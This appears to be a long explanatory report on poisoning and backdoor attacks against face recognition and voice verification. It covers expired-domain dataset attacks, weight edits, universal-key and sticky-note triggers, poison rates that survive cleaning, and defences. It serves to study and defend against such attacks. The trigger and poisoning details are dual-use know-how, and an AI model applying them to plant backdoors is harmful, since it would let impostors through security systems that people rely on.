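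For outsiders and ordinary users, the evidence mostly supports the claim. Enrolling on an iPhone, on a Windows PC or through Azure Face gives a user no documented way to influence the network. Seven in ten participants in Grosse and colleagues' study gave third parties no access to their training data, and few made the data public. Rekognition is a partial exception, but an attacker would depend on AWS selecting his images for training from a very large pool.

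The claim remains untested for insiders and suppliers. Grosse and colleagues' questionnaire also allowed for access by employees and clients, but the figures above cover only third parties. The vendors' documents do not state how many employees, contractors or data suppliers can edit a training set. AWS states that only authorised employees have access to customers' content, which means that some employees do. Access could be described as "often restricted" whether two people or a few hundred had permission to write to the data.

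The paper also argues that backdoor attacks are impractical because attackers usually don't know the details of the target system. This argument is weaker because the insider in the badge attack needed no knowledge of the network.

### Offline, secret and trustworthy data

A vendor that says attackers can't reach its training data may mean that training happens offline, that the data are secret, or that the data are trustworthy. A product can have any one of these properties without the others.

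In offline training, the vendor finishes training the network before releasing it, and enrolment and recognition do not change the weights. The training pictures can still come from any source, including customers. For example, AWS could train a new version of Rekognition entirely offline on photographs that customers uploaded the month before. Offline training also does not remove poison already in the data.

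Keeping training data secret from outsiders obstructs some attacks. Guo and colleagues' flicker attack, for instance, worked best for an attacker who could read most of the training videos. But secrecy guarantees little about what the data contain, as shown by the survey participants who filled a closed training set with mostly public material. An attacker who can edit one of the sources doesn't need to see the finished collection. Secrecy also hinders inspection, since a customer of Azure Face cannot search for poisoned pictures in a training set that Microsoft has not described.

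Data are trustworthy if the vendor has good reason to believe they are genuine, correctly labelled and unaltered since collection. They don't have to be secret. Le Roux and colleagues trained their feature extractors on MS1MV2, a dataset that other researchers also use, and downloading such a dataset doesn't let an attacker change the copy on a vendor's server. If somebody has checked one version carefully, the vendor can confirm that its own copy matches. Training on trustworthy data doesn't have to happen offline either. An employer could retrain a classifier every night on photographs that a guard takes and labels at the front desk, and the data would be as reliable as the guard and the computer that stores them.

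Of these four products, Apple's comes closest to having a clear account of where its training data came from, because Apple collected scans in studies with participants' consent. Someone who agreed to be scanned from many angles is easier to trace than someone who uploaded a picture to a website. Consent protects participants' privacy, but it does not show that the scans were left unaltered afterwards. To judge that, a buyer would need to know who labelled the scans, who could edit them before training, and what Apple checked.

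## How could poisoned data or models enter an offline pipeline?

A vendor can ship a poisoned network even if training ended years before a user enrols. The images, the labels and often the starting weights come from other people, and each of them could alter what they supply.

Poisoned data could pass through several datasets and models before reaching a deployed system. To build MS-Celeb-1M, a 2016 dataset of about 100,000 celebrities, researchers searched Bing for each name and kept around 100 pictures per person without filtering them. Others cleaned the dataset and released it as MS1MV2. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *WebFace260M*, trained a network on MS1MV2 and used it to clean a far larger collection. According to Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, one of InsightFace's downloadable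 models appears to have been trained on part of that larger collection, and engineers design surveillance systems around InsightFace. In principle, a poisoned picture posted on a website in 2015 could affect a surveillance camera whose owner doesn't know about MS-Celeb-1M.

| Stage | Who has access | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Owners of the websites that supply pictures; the collecting team | Samples, and sometimes the name under which a picture arrives |
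| Labelling | Annotators and their employer | Labels, and which samples stay |
| Cleaning | The vendor's engineers; the maker of any network that does the cleaning | Which samples stay, and which labels merge |
| Training | Engineers; the owner of rented computers | Samples, labels and weights |
| Fine-tuning | The supplier of the starting model; whoever fine-tunes it | Weights, plus the samples and labels used for fine-tuning |
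| Delivery | The site that hosts the model; the firm that installs or updates it | Weights |

### Pictures that change behind their links

Because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, some image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with labels, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an outsider could exploit this. If a website's domain name expires after its pictures have been labelled, an attacker can buy the domain and put a different picture at the same address. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that receives the attacker's picture with the original label.

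The attacker can't edit the label, but in a face dataset he hardly needs to. If the address used to hold a photograph of an actor, he can replace it with his own, and anyone who then downloads the dataset will get his photograph labeled with the actor's name. Since the list is public, he can also choose which domains to buy based on the names attached to them.

Three of the datasets Carlini and colleagues examined consist of face images. In May and August 2022, the researchers looked up every domain in the datasets and calculated what share of the images an attacker could control for $1,000.

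| Dataset | Released | Pictures | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

About 4,400 pictures in VGG Face (0.17 per cent) and about 610 in FaceScrub (0.61 per cent) are on cheap expired domains. Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack needed only 57 pictures, but those were all labelled with one person's name, whereas the pictures on the expired domains are of whichever celebrities happened to appear there.

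The attack also affects only people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domain. To check whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests for a year from August 2022. They counted at least three full downloads a month for VGG Face and seven for FaceScrub. Sun and colleagues trained on part of PubFig as late as 2024. This is evidence that researchers have kept using these datasets, but not that any vendor trains a product on them. Newer work tends to use other data. In *Different Defects, Different Effects*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) trained on MS1MV3, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M that comes as ready-cropped face pictures, so buying an expired domain would not alter it.

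A vendor that collects its own pictures from the web faces a different risk. Zhu and colleagues started from a list of four million celebrity names and downloaded up to 200 Google image search results per name. With that method, someone who got a picture to rank for a celebrity's name could supply both the sample and its label. None of these studies measured how hard this would be.

Dataset makers can defend against changed links by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The downloader then discards any picture that doesn't match its hash. FaceScrub and PubFig both have hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that nearly all third-party download programs for them ignored the hashes. VGG Face has no hashes. Strict checking also discards harmless pictures that have changed through things like resizing. In LAION-400M, a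 dataset of 408 million captioned images, about 175 million had changed measurably in such ways within five months of release, and a strict check would reject them all.

### Wrong labels are already common

An attacker's mislabelled pictures can blend in with the many errors already in large face datasets. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, cleaned large samples of two public datasets by hand. They kept 1.76 million of 3.7 million pictures from MS-Celeb-1M and 1.5 million of 2.7 million from MegaFace, which was built from Flickr photos. They concluded that face datasets with more than a million pictures typically contain over 30 per cent noise.

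By comparison, the 5 per cent poison rate that Le Roux and colleagues used for relabelled pictures looks modest, and a vendor that only estimated its overall share of wrong labels might not notice the poison. But random mistakes largely cancel out because they push the network in many directions, whereas poisoned samples all push it in the same one. Carlini and colleagues note that large networks withstand a lot of random noise but that tiny amounts of deliberate poison can produce an error the attacker has chosen.

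Random noise also does harm. Wang and colleagues deliberately corrupted a clean dataset to compare label flips, where a picture of one person in the dataset carries the name of another, with outliers, where the picture shows somebody outside the dataset. Label flips reduced accuracy more. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to remove mislabelled pictures, even if they aren't thinking about attackers.

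One dishonest annotator could tamper with tens of thousands of pictures. Wang and colleagues employed 50 annotators for a month to turn two million raw pictures from the film website IMDb into a clean dataset of 1.7 million, an average of 40,000 raw pictures each. At the speed they measured, 180 to 300 faces an hour, each annotator would need 133 to 222 hours, which leaves little time for a colleague to check the work.

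However, annotators only compared reference photographs of a celebrity with another picture, then drew a box around the same person or reported that the person was absent. A malicious annotator could box the wrong face but couldn't add a picture or pick a different name. To plant the sunglasses backdoor, he would have needed an accomplice to add suitable pictures to the pool. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by placing their insider on a team that both collects and labels the data.

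### What would automatic cleaning catch?

Zhu and colleagues had 260 million faces, too many for annotators to check, so they automated the cleaning. A network converted every face into an embedding. For each celebrity, a program grouped the embeddings by similarity and kept only the largest group, on the assumption that most search results for a name show the right person. It then compared the average embeddings of different celebrities. If two had a cosine similarity above 0.7, it merged them as one person, and if the similarity was between 0.5 and 0.7, it deleted the one with fewer pictures. The team trained a better network on the result and repeated the process from the raw pictures, for three rounds in all. After they also removed duplicates and people who appeared in standard tests, 42 million faces of two million people remained.

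According to an estimate from samples, less than 10 per cent of the 42 million pictures were still wrong, which could mean nearly 4.2 million wrong pictures.

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Dias and colleagues planted poison to test whether cleaning would find it, but the method suggests some likely outcomes. In the sunglasses attack, 57 pictures of various people carry Ana's name. If the cleaning network can recognize faces despite the glasses, it would likely place those pictures far from Ana's main group, and they would be removed. Cleaning would probably also remove five noisy copies of one photograph of the attacker.

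The method could fail badly for people with few photographs. If a search for an obscure actor returns 10 photographs of him and 30 of the attacker, the attacker's photographs form the largest group, and the program deletes the actor's.

Clean-label poison would probably survive cleaning that groups faces by person. The poisoned pictures show the person named, with a small pattern added, so they belong in the main group by any test of identity. Le Roux and colleagues used a poison rate of 30 per cent for this kind of attack, which is a lot to get into a dataset, but the cleaning would do little to reduce it. It also wouldn't help with an antispoofer's training data, because grouping faces by person doesn't check whether the "live" and "spoof" labels are correct.

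An attacker could also exploit the cleaning network. If it had a backdoor that placed anyone wearing the trigger next to Ana, it would classify the mislabelled sunglasses pictures as genuine pictures of Ana and keep them. Zhu and colleagues trained their first cleaning network on a public dataset, so its output depended partly on people they had never met.

Dias and colleagues looked for problems that earlier cleaning had missed in MS1MV3, a dataset of 5.18 million pictures. They used a program that answers questions about images, which flagged 50,938 pictures as cartoons, drawings, paintings or statues. They also compared embeddings and found 1,887 groups of labels in which all the labels seemed to belong to the same person. Removing near-duplicates at their best setting cut the dataset by 15 per cent. They did not search for pictures of the wrong person under an otherwise correct label,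 the defect that most resembles poison.

When Dias and colleagues removed the 50,938 non-photographs and retrained the network, its average accuracy on five standard tests rose from 97.20 to 97.23 per cent. A vendor that judged its data by the trained network's accuracy would hardly have noticed the non-photographs. A backdoor designed to leave ordinary accuracy unchanged would be at least as hard to notice.

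### Outsourced training and insiders

Training at this scale needs so much hardware that a small company has good reason to rent it. On the full cleaned dataset, Zhu and colleagues' network took 233 hours to train on one machine with eight graphics processors and nine hours on 32 such machines.

Unnervik and colleagues list four ways a buyer could end up with a backdoored model: through rented computers, somebody else's dataset, a pre-trained model, or a malicious person on the development team. Checking the data guards against only some of these, because whoever runs the training can change the rule the network learns by, and an inspector could then check every picture in the dataset and find nothing wrong.

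Retraining the network and comparing the weights is a weak check, because training involves random choices and even untampered runs differ. Dias and colleagues trained every version of their network twice with different random starting points and got slightly different results each time.

Even full control of training doesn't guarantee a working backdoor. Unnervik and colleagues tried to make FaceNet mistake one chosen person for another whenever a pattern appeared on the first person's face. The attack succeeded 98.74 per cent of the time on average with a large checkerboard on the cheek, but only 39.35 per cent with a small white square, even with training extended to as many as 500 passes through the data. Results with the square also varied greatly between networks. Some of the networks became worse at recognising the two people when no pattern was present, which an alert tester might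 notice.

### Editing the weights afterwards

An attacker who can alter a finished model doesn't need to poison its training data. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023), Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir describe an attack that changes only the network's last layer. The attacker needs the weights and some photographs of the targeted people, but no training data, further training or knowledge of who will enrol. In their scenario, the attacker downloads a public model, edits it and uploads it as an improved version. Companies often fine-tune only the last layer, so an edit there looks ordinary.

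One form of the attack makes the network fail to recognise a chosen person, and the other makes it treat two chosen people as the same person.

In the office door example, Ana's template is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and her Monday picture gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), which points in nearly the same direction. Suppose the edited network discards that shared direction. This leaves only the small differences between her two pictures, (0.1, −0.1, 0) for the template and (−0.1, 0.1, 0) for the Monday picture, and these point in opposite directions. Ben's embeddings point elsewhere, so they lose little. Suppose his template is (0, 0.6, 0.8), as before, and a new picture of him gives (0, 0.8, 0.6).

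| Comparison | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's picture with Ana's template | 0.96 | −1 |
| Ben's picture with Ben's template | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With 512 numbers instead of three, what remains of Ana's pictures would point in unrelated directions, so the similarity between them would usually fall to about 0, still far too low to open the door. To merge Ana and Ben, the attacker removes the direction in which they differ. Both templates then become (0.4, 0.6, 0.4), so the system can no longer distinguish them.

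Zehavi and colleagues tested this on FaceNet models. When they hid one of ten celebrities, the network failed to match two pictures of that person 97.02 to 98.31 per cent of the time. Hiding all ten in the same model still worked at least 96.39 per cent of the time, and accuracy on other people fell from 99.35 to 98.87 per cent. When they merged the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, the network accepted pictures of one as the other 98.47 per cent of the time.

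These celebrities may well have been in the networks' training data, so the tests don't isolate how the attack works on complete strangers. But the method doesn't require the victim to be a training class, and that requirement was the main obstacle to the badge attack. The attacker does need to know who the target is and have photographs of them. A security guard's employer could easily meet these requirements, as could a wanted man who expects a particular airport to use a particular public model.

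Zehavi and colleagues repeated the tests with a stricter matching threshold, chosen on pairs of similar-looking people. Across randomly chosen targets, the success rate for merging two people fell from 94.82 to 77.48 per cent, while the rate for hiding a person rose slightly, from 97.41 to 99.48 per cent. The stricter threshold would therefore better protect an office door, but it would not help a watchlist camera detect someone trying to stay hidden.

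The simple form of the edit removes a direction from the last layer, which a buyer with the weights could detect by calculation. Zehavi and colleagues also describe a variant that doesn't leave this trace.

### Has anyone done it?

There is stronger evidence that people have gained access than that they have used it for poisoning. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the case of Clearview AI, which sells face search to police forces. In 2020 a security researcher found that the company's code repository, though protected by a password, let any outsider register an account. The repository contained keys to cloud storage holding about 70,000 videos. An intruder might have been able to poison the training data if the keys allowed him to overwrite files that were used in training. The case does not establish that anyone altered training images or model weights.

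Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used their expired-domain attack by searching two datasets of captioned images for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one in the first dataset, whose new owner was showing advertisements, and none in the second. They did not search the three face datasets this way. Unnervik and colleagues write that, without thorough ways of detecting backdoors, one can only speculate about whether attackers have planted any in real products. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that there are none, though it is some reason not to assume they are common.

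### What a buyer can check

A buyer can ask the vendor where its pictures came from and, if it downloaded them from links, whether its software checked the hashes. Checking has become easier for some datasets, since six of the ten that Carlini and colleagues studied adopted the checks they recommended. A buyer can also ask who can change pictures, labels and weights, whether the vendor logs those changes, and which public model, if any, the network started from. If there was one, comparing the hash of the vendor's copy with the original supplier's will reveal any change made in between, but not whether the original was clean.

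Almost half of the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey fine-tuned other people's models, so for many buyers, the vendor's model will have originated with a third company. Some vendors will refuse to say where their model came from, or won't know.

Unnervik and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on the vendor's honesty. The buyer gives the same picture to two face recognition models. Their embeddings aren't directly comparable, so the buyer trains a simple conversion on about 13,000 unlabelled faces to map one model's embeddings into the other's embedding space. Normally the two embeddings should then be roughly similar. If the picture triggers a backdoor in one model, that model's embedding matches the victim while the other's matches the person actually in the picture, and the low similarity raises an alarm.

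The researchers tried this with FaceNet and InsightFace models, using the checkerboard and the small square as triggers. The results depend heavily on how many false alarms the buyer will tolerate. When the test wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary pictures, it missed 22 per cent of the triggered ones on average and 49 per cent in the worst pairing. When it flagged 5 per cent, it missed 13 per cent in the worst pairing, but an office where 200 people come in every morning would have ten false alarms a day. At 0.1 per cent, the office would have one every five days, but the test missed up to 91 per cent of triggered pictures.

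The test can detect a backdoor even if neither model is trustworthy, but the buyer needs a trusted model to work out which of the two has it. The test fails if both models contain the same backdoor, which Unnervik and colleagues consider hard for an attacker to arrange. This may be easier if both models were trained on the same public dataset, so a buyer should choose two with as little shared history as possible. The buyer also has to run both models on every picture and have access to their embeddings, which rules out any online service that returns only a match or a score.

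## Does a backdoor work on people the model never saw in training?

The badge attack ties a trigger to a name in the training set, but a vendor's feature extractor wasn't trained on Ana's data. An attacker can try to get around this in two ways. He can train the network to match his own face or voice with everybody's, so that it doesn't matter who enrols. Or he can train it to match all wearers of a certain pattern with one another, and have an accomplice enrol while wearing it. The second approach has worked far better against modern face recognition, but it lets him pass only as the accomplice.

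### A face that matches everyone's

Guo and colleagues took the first approach with their Master Key backdoor of 2021. Their network turns each of two photographs into an embedding, a list of 1,792 numbers, and takes the differences between the two lists. It then uses two further layers, instead of a fixed formula such as cosine similarity, that have learned to estimate the probability that both photographs show the same person. The system accepts if that probability is above 0.5.

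Such a network learns from pairs of photographs labelled "same" or "different", so the attacker doesn't need a victim's name. He picks some training pairs at random, replaces one photograph in each with one of himself, and labels the pair "same", which teaches the network to match his face with anybody's.

The researchers trained on VGGFace2 after removing 564 people who also appear in the two test sets, so the attack had to work on people the model had not seen in training. The three researchers took turns as the attacker, each using ten of their own photographs for training and three new ones for the test. The table gives the results on Labeled Faces in the Wild, with 5,749 people enrolled.

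| Share of training pairs poisoned | Success with one photograph | Success within three tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% |
| 1% | 56–79% | 84–86% |
| 2% | 82–97% | 95–99% |
| 3% | 85–98% | 99% |

Accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly moved, from 94.51 per cent without poison to between 93.14 and 94.36 per cent with it.

The training set contained more than 20 million pairs, so a poison rate of 1 per cent means over 200,000 poisoned pairs, all made from ten photographs. Someone who runs the training can easily produce these, but a data supplier who delivers single photographs with names can't, because the vendor forms the pairs. The supplier would have to submit his own face under a great many names.

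Guo and colleagues froze the feature extractor and trained only the layers that compare its outputs, which is an unusual place for a backdoor. The office door compares embeddings by cosine similarity, so it has no such layers to poison. The experiment shows that a learned matcher can carry a backdoor that affects people who enrol later, but not whether a feature extractor can. The clean network also scored well below what Schroff and colleagues had reached on the same test six years earlier.

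### Voices that match everyone's

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network*, tried something similar on a system that checks a claimed identity by voice. This system does compare embeddings by cosine similarity. The attacker again controls the training, and the researchers tested two ways of using that control. In one, they replaced some speakers' recordings with the attacker's and otherwise trained as usual. In the other, they inserted the attacker's recordings separately and changed the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, to reward the network for matching the attacker with everyone.

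The changed loss made most of the difference. The success rate was 75 to 92 per cent with it, depending on the dataset and how the researchers chose the recordings, and 10 to 36 per cent with the ordinary loss. A dishonest data supplier can carry out something like the ordinary-loss attack but cannot change the loss. Even for the higher figures, the test favoured the attacker, because Zhao and colleagues used the same ten recordings as in training and counted a success if any one of them got through.

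*MASTERKEY* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a separate project despite the name, assumes an attacker with much less knowledge and access. He has no recording of any victim, doesn't know the target model and can't reach the provider's own training data. He publishes a dataset, or a finished model, and waits for a provider to use it. To prepare the dataset, he runs recordings of many speakers through a substitute model, finds the embedding closest to all of theirs on average, and synthesises about three seconds of speech in that voice. He then adds the clip to every speaker's recordings, under that speaker's name.

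The researchers fine-tuned six existing models on such data, with the clip making up 15 per cent of each speaker's audio, and attacked 310 speakers they had kept out of training. Success rates ranged from 71 to 100 per cent. They also report successful attacks over the air and over a telephone line.

However, two of the six models already accepted the clip for 52 and 64 per cent of speakers before any poisoning, apparently because an average voice is close to many real ones. These starting rates matter most when little of the data is poisoned. Guo, Chen and colleagues stress that the attack still succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time on three of four models at a poison rate of 1 per cent, but one of those three had started at 52 per cent. On the fourth, the simplest network, the attack failed completely once the poison rate fell below 9 per cent, or once fewer than three quarters of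 the speakers carried the clip. A provider might also notice the damage to ordinary use. For ECAPA, a widely used model, the equal error rate, at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, rose from 5.6 per cent to between 9.6 and 12.4 per cent.

These percentages are hard to compare with each other, let alone with those for faces. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* notes that research on audio poisoning still lacks standard benchmarks and threat models.

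### A pattern that matches an accomplice

*Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* (Voth, Dane and colleagues, 2025) found that backdoors designed for closed-set classifiers performed poorly on open-set face recognition, and introduced a new loss that helps a feature extractor learn the trigger. To use this loss, an attacker has to alter both the data and the training procedure. The same is true of *FIDA* (2026), which plants a backdoor in face encoders trained without identity labels by giving them a new training objective.

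Le Roux and colleagues showed that poisoned data alone can be enough to make a backdoor work on people the model never saw in training. In their all-to-one attack, the attacker adds a trigger to random pictures in the training set and labels them all as one person already in the set. The extractor learns to map any face with the trigger to one small region of its feature space. The person whose label was used plays no further part in the attack.

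Suppose the office buys this extractor, and the trigger is a sticky note held to the face. Chloe is working with the attacker and enrols with the note in place, so the system stores (0, −0.6, 0.8) instead of her usual embedding. The attacker later arrives with a similar note, and the network converts his picture into (0, −0.8, 0.6). His similarity is 0.96 to Chloe's template, −0.48 to Ana's and 0 to Ben's.

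The system admits him as Chloe, and it would do the same for anyone else wearing a sticky note. The backdoor therefore lets people share one person's access, much like passing round a badge. It doesn't let him pass as Ana unless somebody persuades her to enrol with a sticky note on her face.

Le Roux and colleagues trained five extractor designs on clean MS1MV2 data, then fine-tuned them on poisoned data. One trigger was a small square of random pixels in the corner of the face, and another was a faint wave pattern across the whole face. With 5 per cent of the pictures poisoned and relabelled, two different people with the same trigger matched 100 per cent of the time. This held for both triggers, all five designs and all seven test sets.

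This attack requires control of the labels. In the clean-label version, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that really show the chosen person. The small square then succeeded at most 7.3 per cent of the time on the four designs that trained properly, while the wave pattern succeeded 6 to 84 per cent of the time. A larger mask-like pattern reached 100 per cent on the one design tested with it. The stated poison rate for clean-label attacks was 30 per cent, presumably of the chosen person's pictures, since no single person appears in 30 per cent of the dataset.

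Ordinary tests showed little sign of the poisoning. With the threshold set to allow one false acceptance in 10,000, the MobileFaceNet extractor wrongly rejected 15.3 per cent of genuine pairs before poisoning with the square and 20.1 per cent afterwards. GhostFaceNet, another design, wrongly rejected 30.7 per cent before and 26.3 per cent afterwards.

This success seems to contradict the finding of Voth and colleagues that conventional backdoors don't transfer. The size of the training sets may explain much of the difference. Voth and colleagues trained their conventionally backdoored classifiers on between 5 and 100 people, and the resulting networks were also bad at ordinary recognition of people they hadn't seen in training. MS1MV2 is large enough to train a good feature extractor, and the backdoor then seems to generalise to new people as ordinary recognition does.

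### Why an accomplice makes such a difference

Le Roux and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no accomplice. They put the trigger on random pictures and shuffled their identity labels, hoping that a face with the trigger would match everyone. In a second version, they changed the loss to pull faces with the trigger towards clean ones. Neither version succeeded more than 15.2 per cent of the time, and the highest rates came from the extractors that had trained worst.

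Part of the difficulty is geometric. A good extractor gives unrelated people templates that are roughly at right angles to one another. If some templates are exactly at right angles and the attacker's embedding has length 1, the squares of his similarities to those templates add up to at most 1. Each similarity above 0.5 adds more than 0.25 to that sum, so he can score above 0.5 against at most three of those people. At a threshold of 0.35, the one in *City Sentinel*, the limit is eight. An attacker could get around the limit by making the network push everyone's templates closer together, but then ordinary users would start to match each other too.

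The all-to-one attack avoids this problem because it needs only one region of the space, away from everyone else. The Master Key avoids it because learned comparison layers don't have to follow the geometry of cosine similarity.

Training the extractors on shuffled names did not produce a universal key, but they matched two faces between 95.5 and 100 per cent of the time when both carried the trigger. An attacker who got this result would still have a backdoor that an accomplice could use.

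### How few poisoned pictures are enough?

Le Roux and colleagues lowered the poison rate for one extractor, MobileFaceNet, with the small square as the trigger. The attack worked down to a rate of 0.0005, or one picture in 2,000, and failed at 0.0001.

The counts in this table are approximate because the paper doesn't give the size of MS1MV2. They use the 5.18 million pictures in MS1MV3, a closely related dataset. A batch is the group of pictures the network processes before each time it adjusts its weights, here 1,024.

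| Poison rate | Poisoned pictures, if the set has 5.18 million | Average per batch | Batches with none | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 259,000 | 51 | Almost 0% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 5,180 | 1.02 | 36% | 96.1–99.3% |
| 0.0005 | 2,590 | 0.51 | 60% | 99.5–100% |
| 0.0001 | 518 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.4–4.2% |

The researchers suggest that at the lowest poisoning rate, 0.0001, poisoned pictures appear so rarely that the extractor forgets the trigger between one poisoned batch and the next. The batch frequencies are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. A poisoned batch comes along about every ten batches at 0.0001 and about every two or three at 0.0005, where the attack works almost perfectly. The forgetting would therefore have to start somewhere between those two rates.

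The lower rate also means a fifth as many different poisoned pictures and a fifth as many repetitions, and either could be why the backdoor failed. A test could keep the 518 pictures and increase the batch size to 5,120, which would bring the average number of poisoned pictures per batch back to 0.51. If the backdoor returned, the batch explanation would be much more plausible. Le Roux and colleagues report no such test, so a vendor shouldn't treat 0.0005 as a safety limit that holds for its own batch size and training schedule.

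Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack succeeded at about the same poisoning rate that failed here, but the two rates aren't comparable because their training sampled each person equally.

Le Roux and colleagues recommend training on many people and capping the number of pictures per person. This looks like good advice against the basic attack, which puts all 2,590 poisoned pictures under one name. MS-Celeb-1M collected only about a hundred pictures of each celebrity. With a cap of 100, the attacker could poison at most about 0.00002 of a set this size under one name, a fifth of the rate at which the attack failed. He could respond by spreading the pictures over many names. The shuffled-name experiment suggests that this can work at a rate of 5 per cent, but there are no results at lower rates.

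### From the camera to the match

A trigger that fools an extractor in isolation still has to get past the detector and the antispoofer. Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two antispoofers and five extractors into 20 pipelines, and tested 15 attack scenarios with at most one poisoned network in each pipeline. They measured what they call the survival rate:

survival = share of faces detected × share of those that pass the antispoofer × share of the remaining pairs that match

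For the small square, in a pipeline with the MobileNetV1 detector, the AENet antispoofer and a poisoned MobileFaceNet, this gives 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978 = 0.198. The attack succeeds about one time in five in this pipeline, compared with every time on the extractor alone.

The column labelled "false rejection rate" for the antispoofer in the published tables appears to give the share of faces that pass. It lists 96.0 per cent for clean, live faces. A rejection rate that high would make the system useless, and it conflicts with the 2.8 per cent error rate measured for the same antispoofer on its own. If the column does show the pass rate, AENet passes 96 per cent of ordinary live faces but only 20.5 per cent of live faces with the square.

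The next table compares several attacks in this pipeline. The last column gives the survival rate after replacing AENet with the other antispoofer, MobileNetV2.

| Poisoned network and trigger | Detected | Passes AENet | Matches | Survival | Survival with MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor, small square | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| Extractor, whole-face waves | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% | 68.4% |
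| Antispoofer, glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 40.3% |
| Antispoofer, whole-face waves | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% | 79.9% |
| Detector, square seen as a face | 99.9% | 58.3% | 99.7% | 58.1% | 27.6% |
| Detector, waves that tilt the face | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% | 0.9% |
| None (FIBA) | 97.6% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% | 26.0% |

In the second-to-last attack, the poisoned detector misplaces the eyes and mouth whenever the waves are present, so the system aligns the face incorrectly. The extractor produces similar features for all the distorted faces. AENet accepts nearly all of these faces, but MobileNetV2 rejects almost all of them, so the highest survival rate in the table depends as much on AENet as on the attack.

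The wave pattern's 71.3 per cent overstates the effect of poisoning the extractor. In the antispoofer attack with the same waves, a clean extractor still matched different people 89.6 per cent of the time, and poisoning it raised this only to 95.3 per cent. The comparison is rough because one test used spoofs and the other used live faces, but most of the effect seems to come from covering two faces with the same pattern. By contrast, a clean MobileFaceNet matched different people wearing a similar square only 2.9 per cent of the time, so poisoning accounts for nearly all of the square's effect.

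FIBA, the attack from *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, uses a mask pattern that makes a clean extractor produce similar embeddings for everyone who wears it. Its survival rate of 23.6 per cent is slightly higher than the poisoned extractor's rate with the small square trigger. In this pipeline, an attacker who already has an accomplice would have gained only a smaller, less conspicuous trigger by also poisoning the vendor's data.

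The survival rate covers only one pass through the detector and antispoofer. That is reasonable if Chloe has already enrolled with the trigger. If her enrolment picture must pass the same checks, and each picture gets one independent attempt, the rate falls to about 4 per cent for the square and about 53 per cent for the waves. In practice, Chloe could probably try several times.

The researchers also added a network that rejects poor-quality pictures before they reach the antispoofer. Survival fell to 29.8 per cent for the waves but rose to 51.3 per cent for the square. An extra filter can only reject faces, so it can't have caused the rise on its own. The two experiments must have differed in some other way, so the result is weak evidence for or against quality checks.

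### A sticky note in front of a camera

All these results came from patterns added to digital pictures. For a physical test, Le Roux and colleagues took 20 photographs of a beige sticky note held at different angles and used them to poison a MobileFaceNet extractor. The attack succeeded every time on digital pictures. They then photographed ten people with the note, nine times over two days, and ran the pictures through a complete pipeline.

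About 70 per cent of the attempts survived when both pictures came from the same day, compared with about 20 per cent when they came from different days. The researchers attributed the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting. The lower figure is more relevant to an office door, since an accomplice would usually enrol days or weeks before the attacker arrived. The note also stopped working if a hand covered two of its sides, somebody crossed it out with a pen, or the holder squeezed it so that the light fell unevenly.

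This test used only ten people, but it is probably the best evidence that the backdoor works on people the model never saw in training. MS1MV2 and several of the public test sets contain celebrities. Guo and colleagues describe removing the overlap, but Le Roux and colleagues don't. The overlap may matter little, since the trigger is supposed to override the identity of the face, but the ten people photographed for the experiment are much less likely to have been in the training data.

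A printed version of the detector attack did better, surviving more than 95 per cent of the time when the accomplice and the attacker showed the same sheet of paper. The poisoned detector detects the printed pattern as a face, so the system compares the pattern with itself. The version that tilts faces was unstable in front of a real camera, and the researchers gave no rate for it.

### Removing the identity that the network learns first

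Le Roux and colleagues noticed that an extractor trained from scratch usually learns the poisoned identity faster than the genuine ones, because a simple pattern is easier to learn than a face. Their defence, early identity pruning, tracks how accurately the network recognises each person in the training set. From the 500th batch on, it deletes the best-recognised person every 500 batches until ten are gone. This removes at least nine genuine identities, which hardly matters in a set with thousands.

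In the reported experiments, the method removed the poisoned identity early for all five extractor designs. Attack success was zero after batch 3,000, and the finished networks performed about as well as clean ones. The text describes the method correctly, but the printed pseudocode mistakenly selects the person with the lowest accuracy instead of the highest.

The defence may have been tested against an easy attack. If the test used the paper's usual poisoning rate of 5 per cent, one name would have carried roughly 259,000 pictures, and a vendor could have found it by counting the pictures under each name. A rate near 0.05 per cent would be a harder test, because the trigger would appear far less often in training and the network might not learn it first. An attacker could also spread the pictures over more than ten names, or choose a trigger that takes longer to learn. Le Roux and colleagues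 don't report results for any of these cases.

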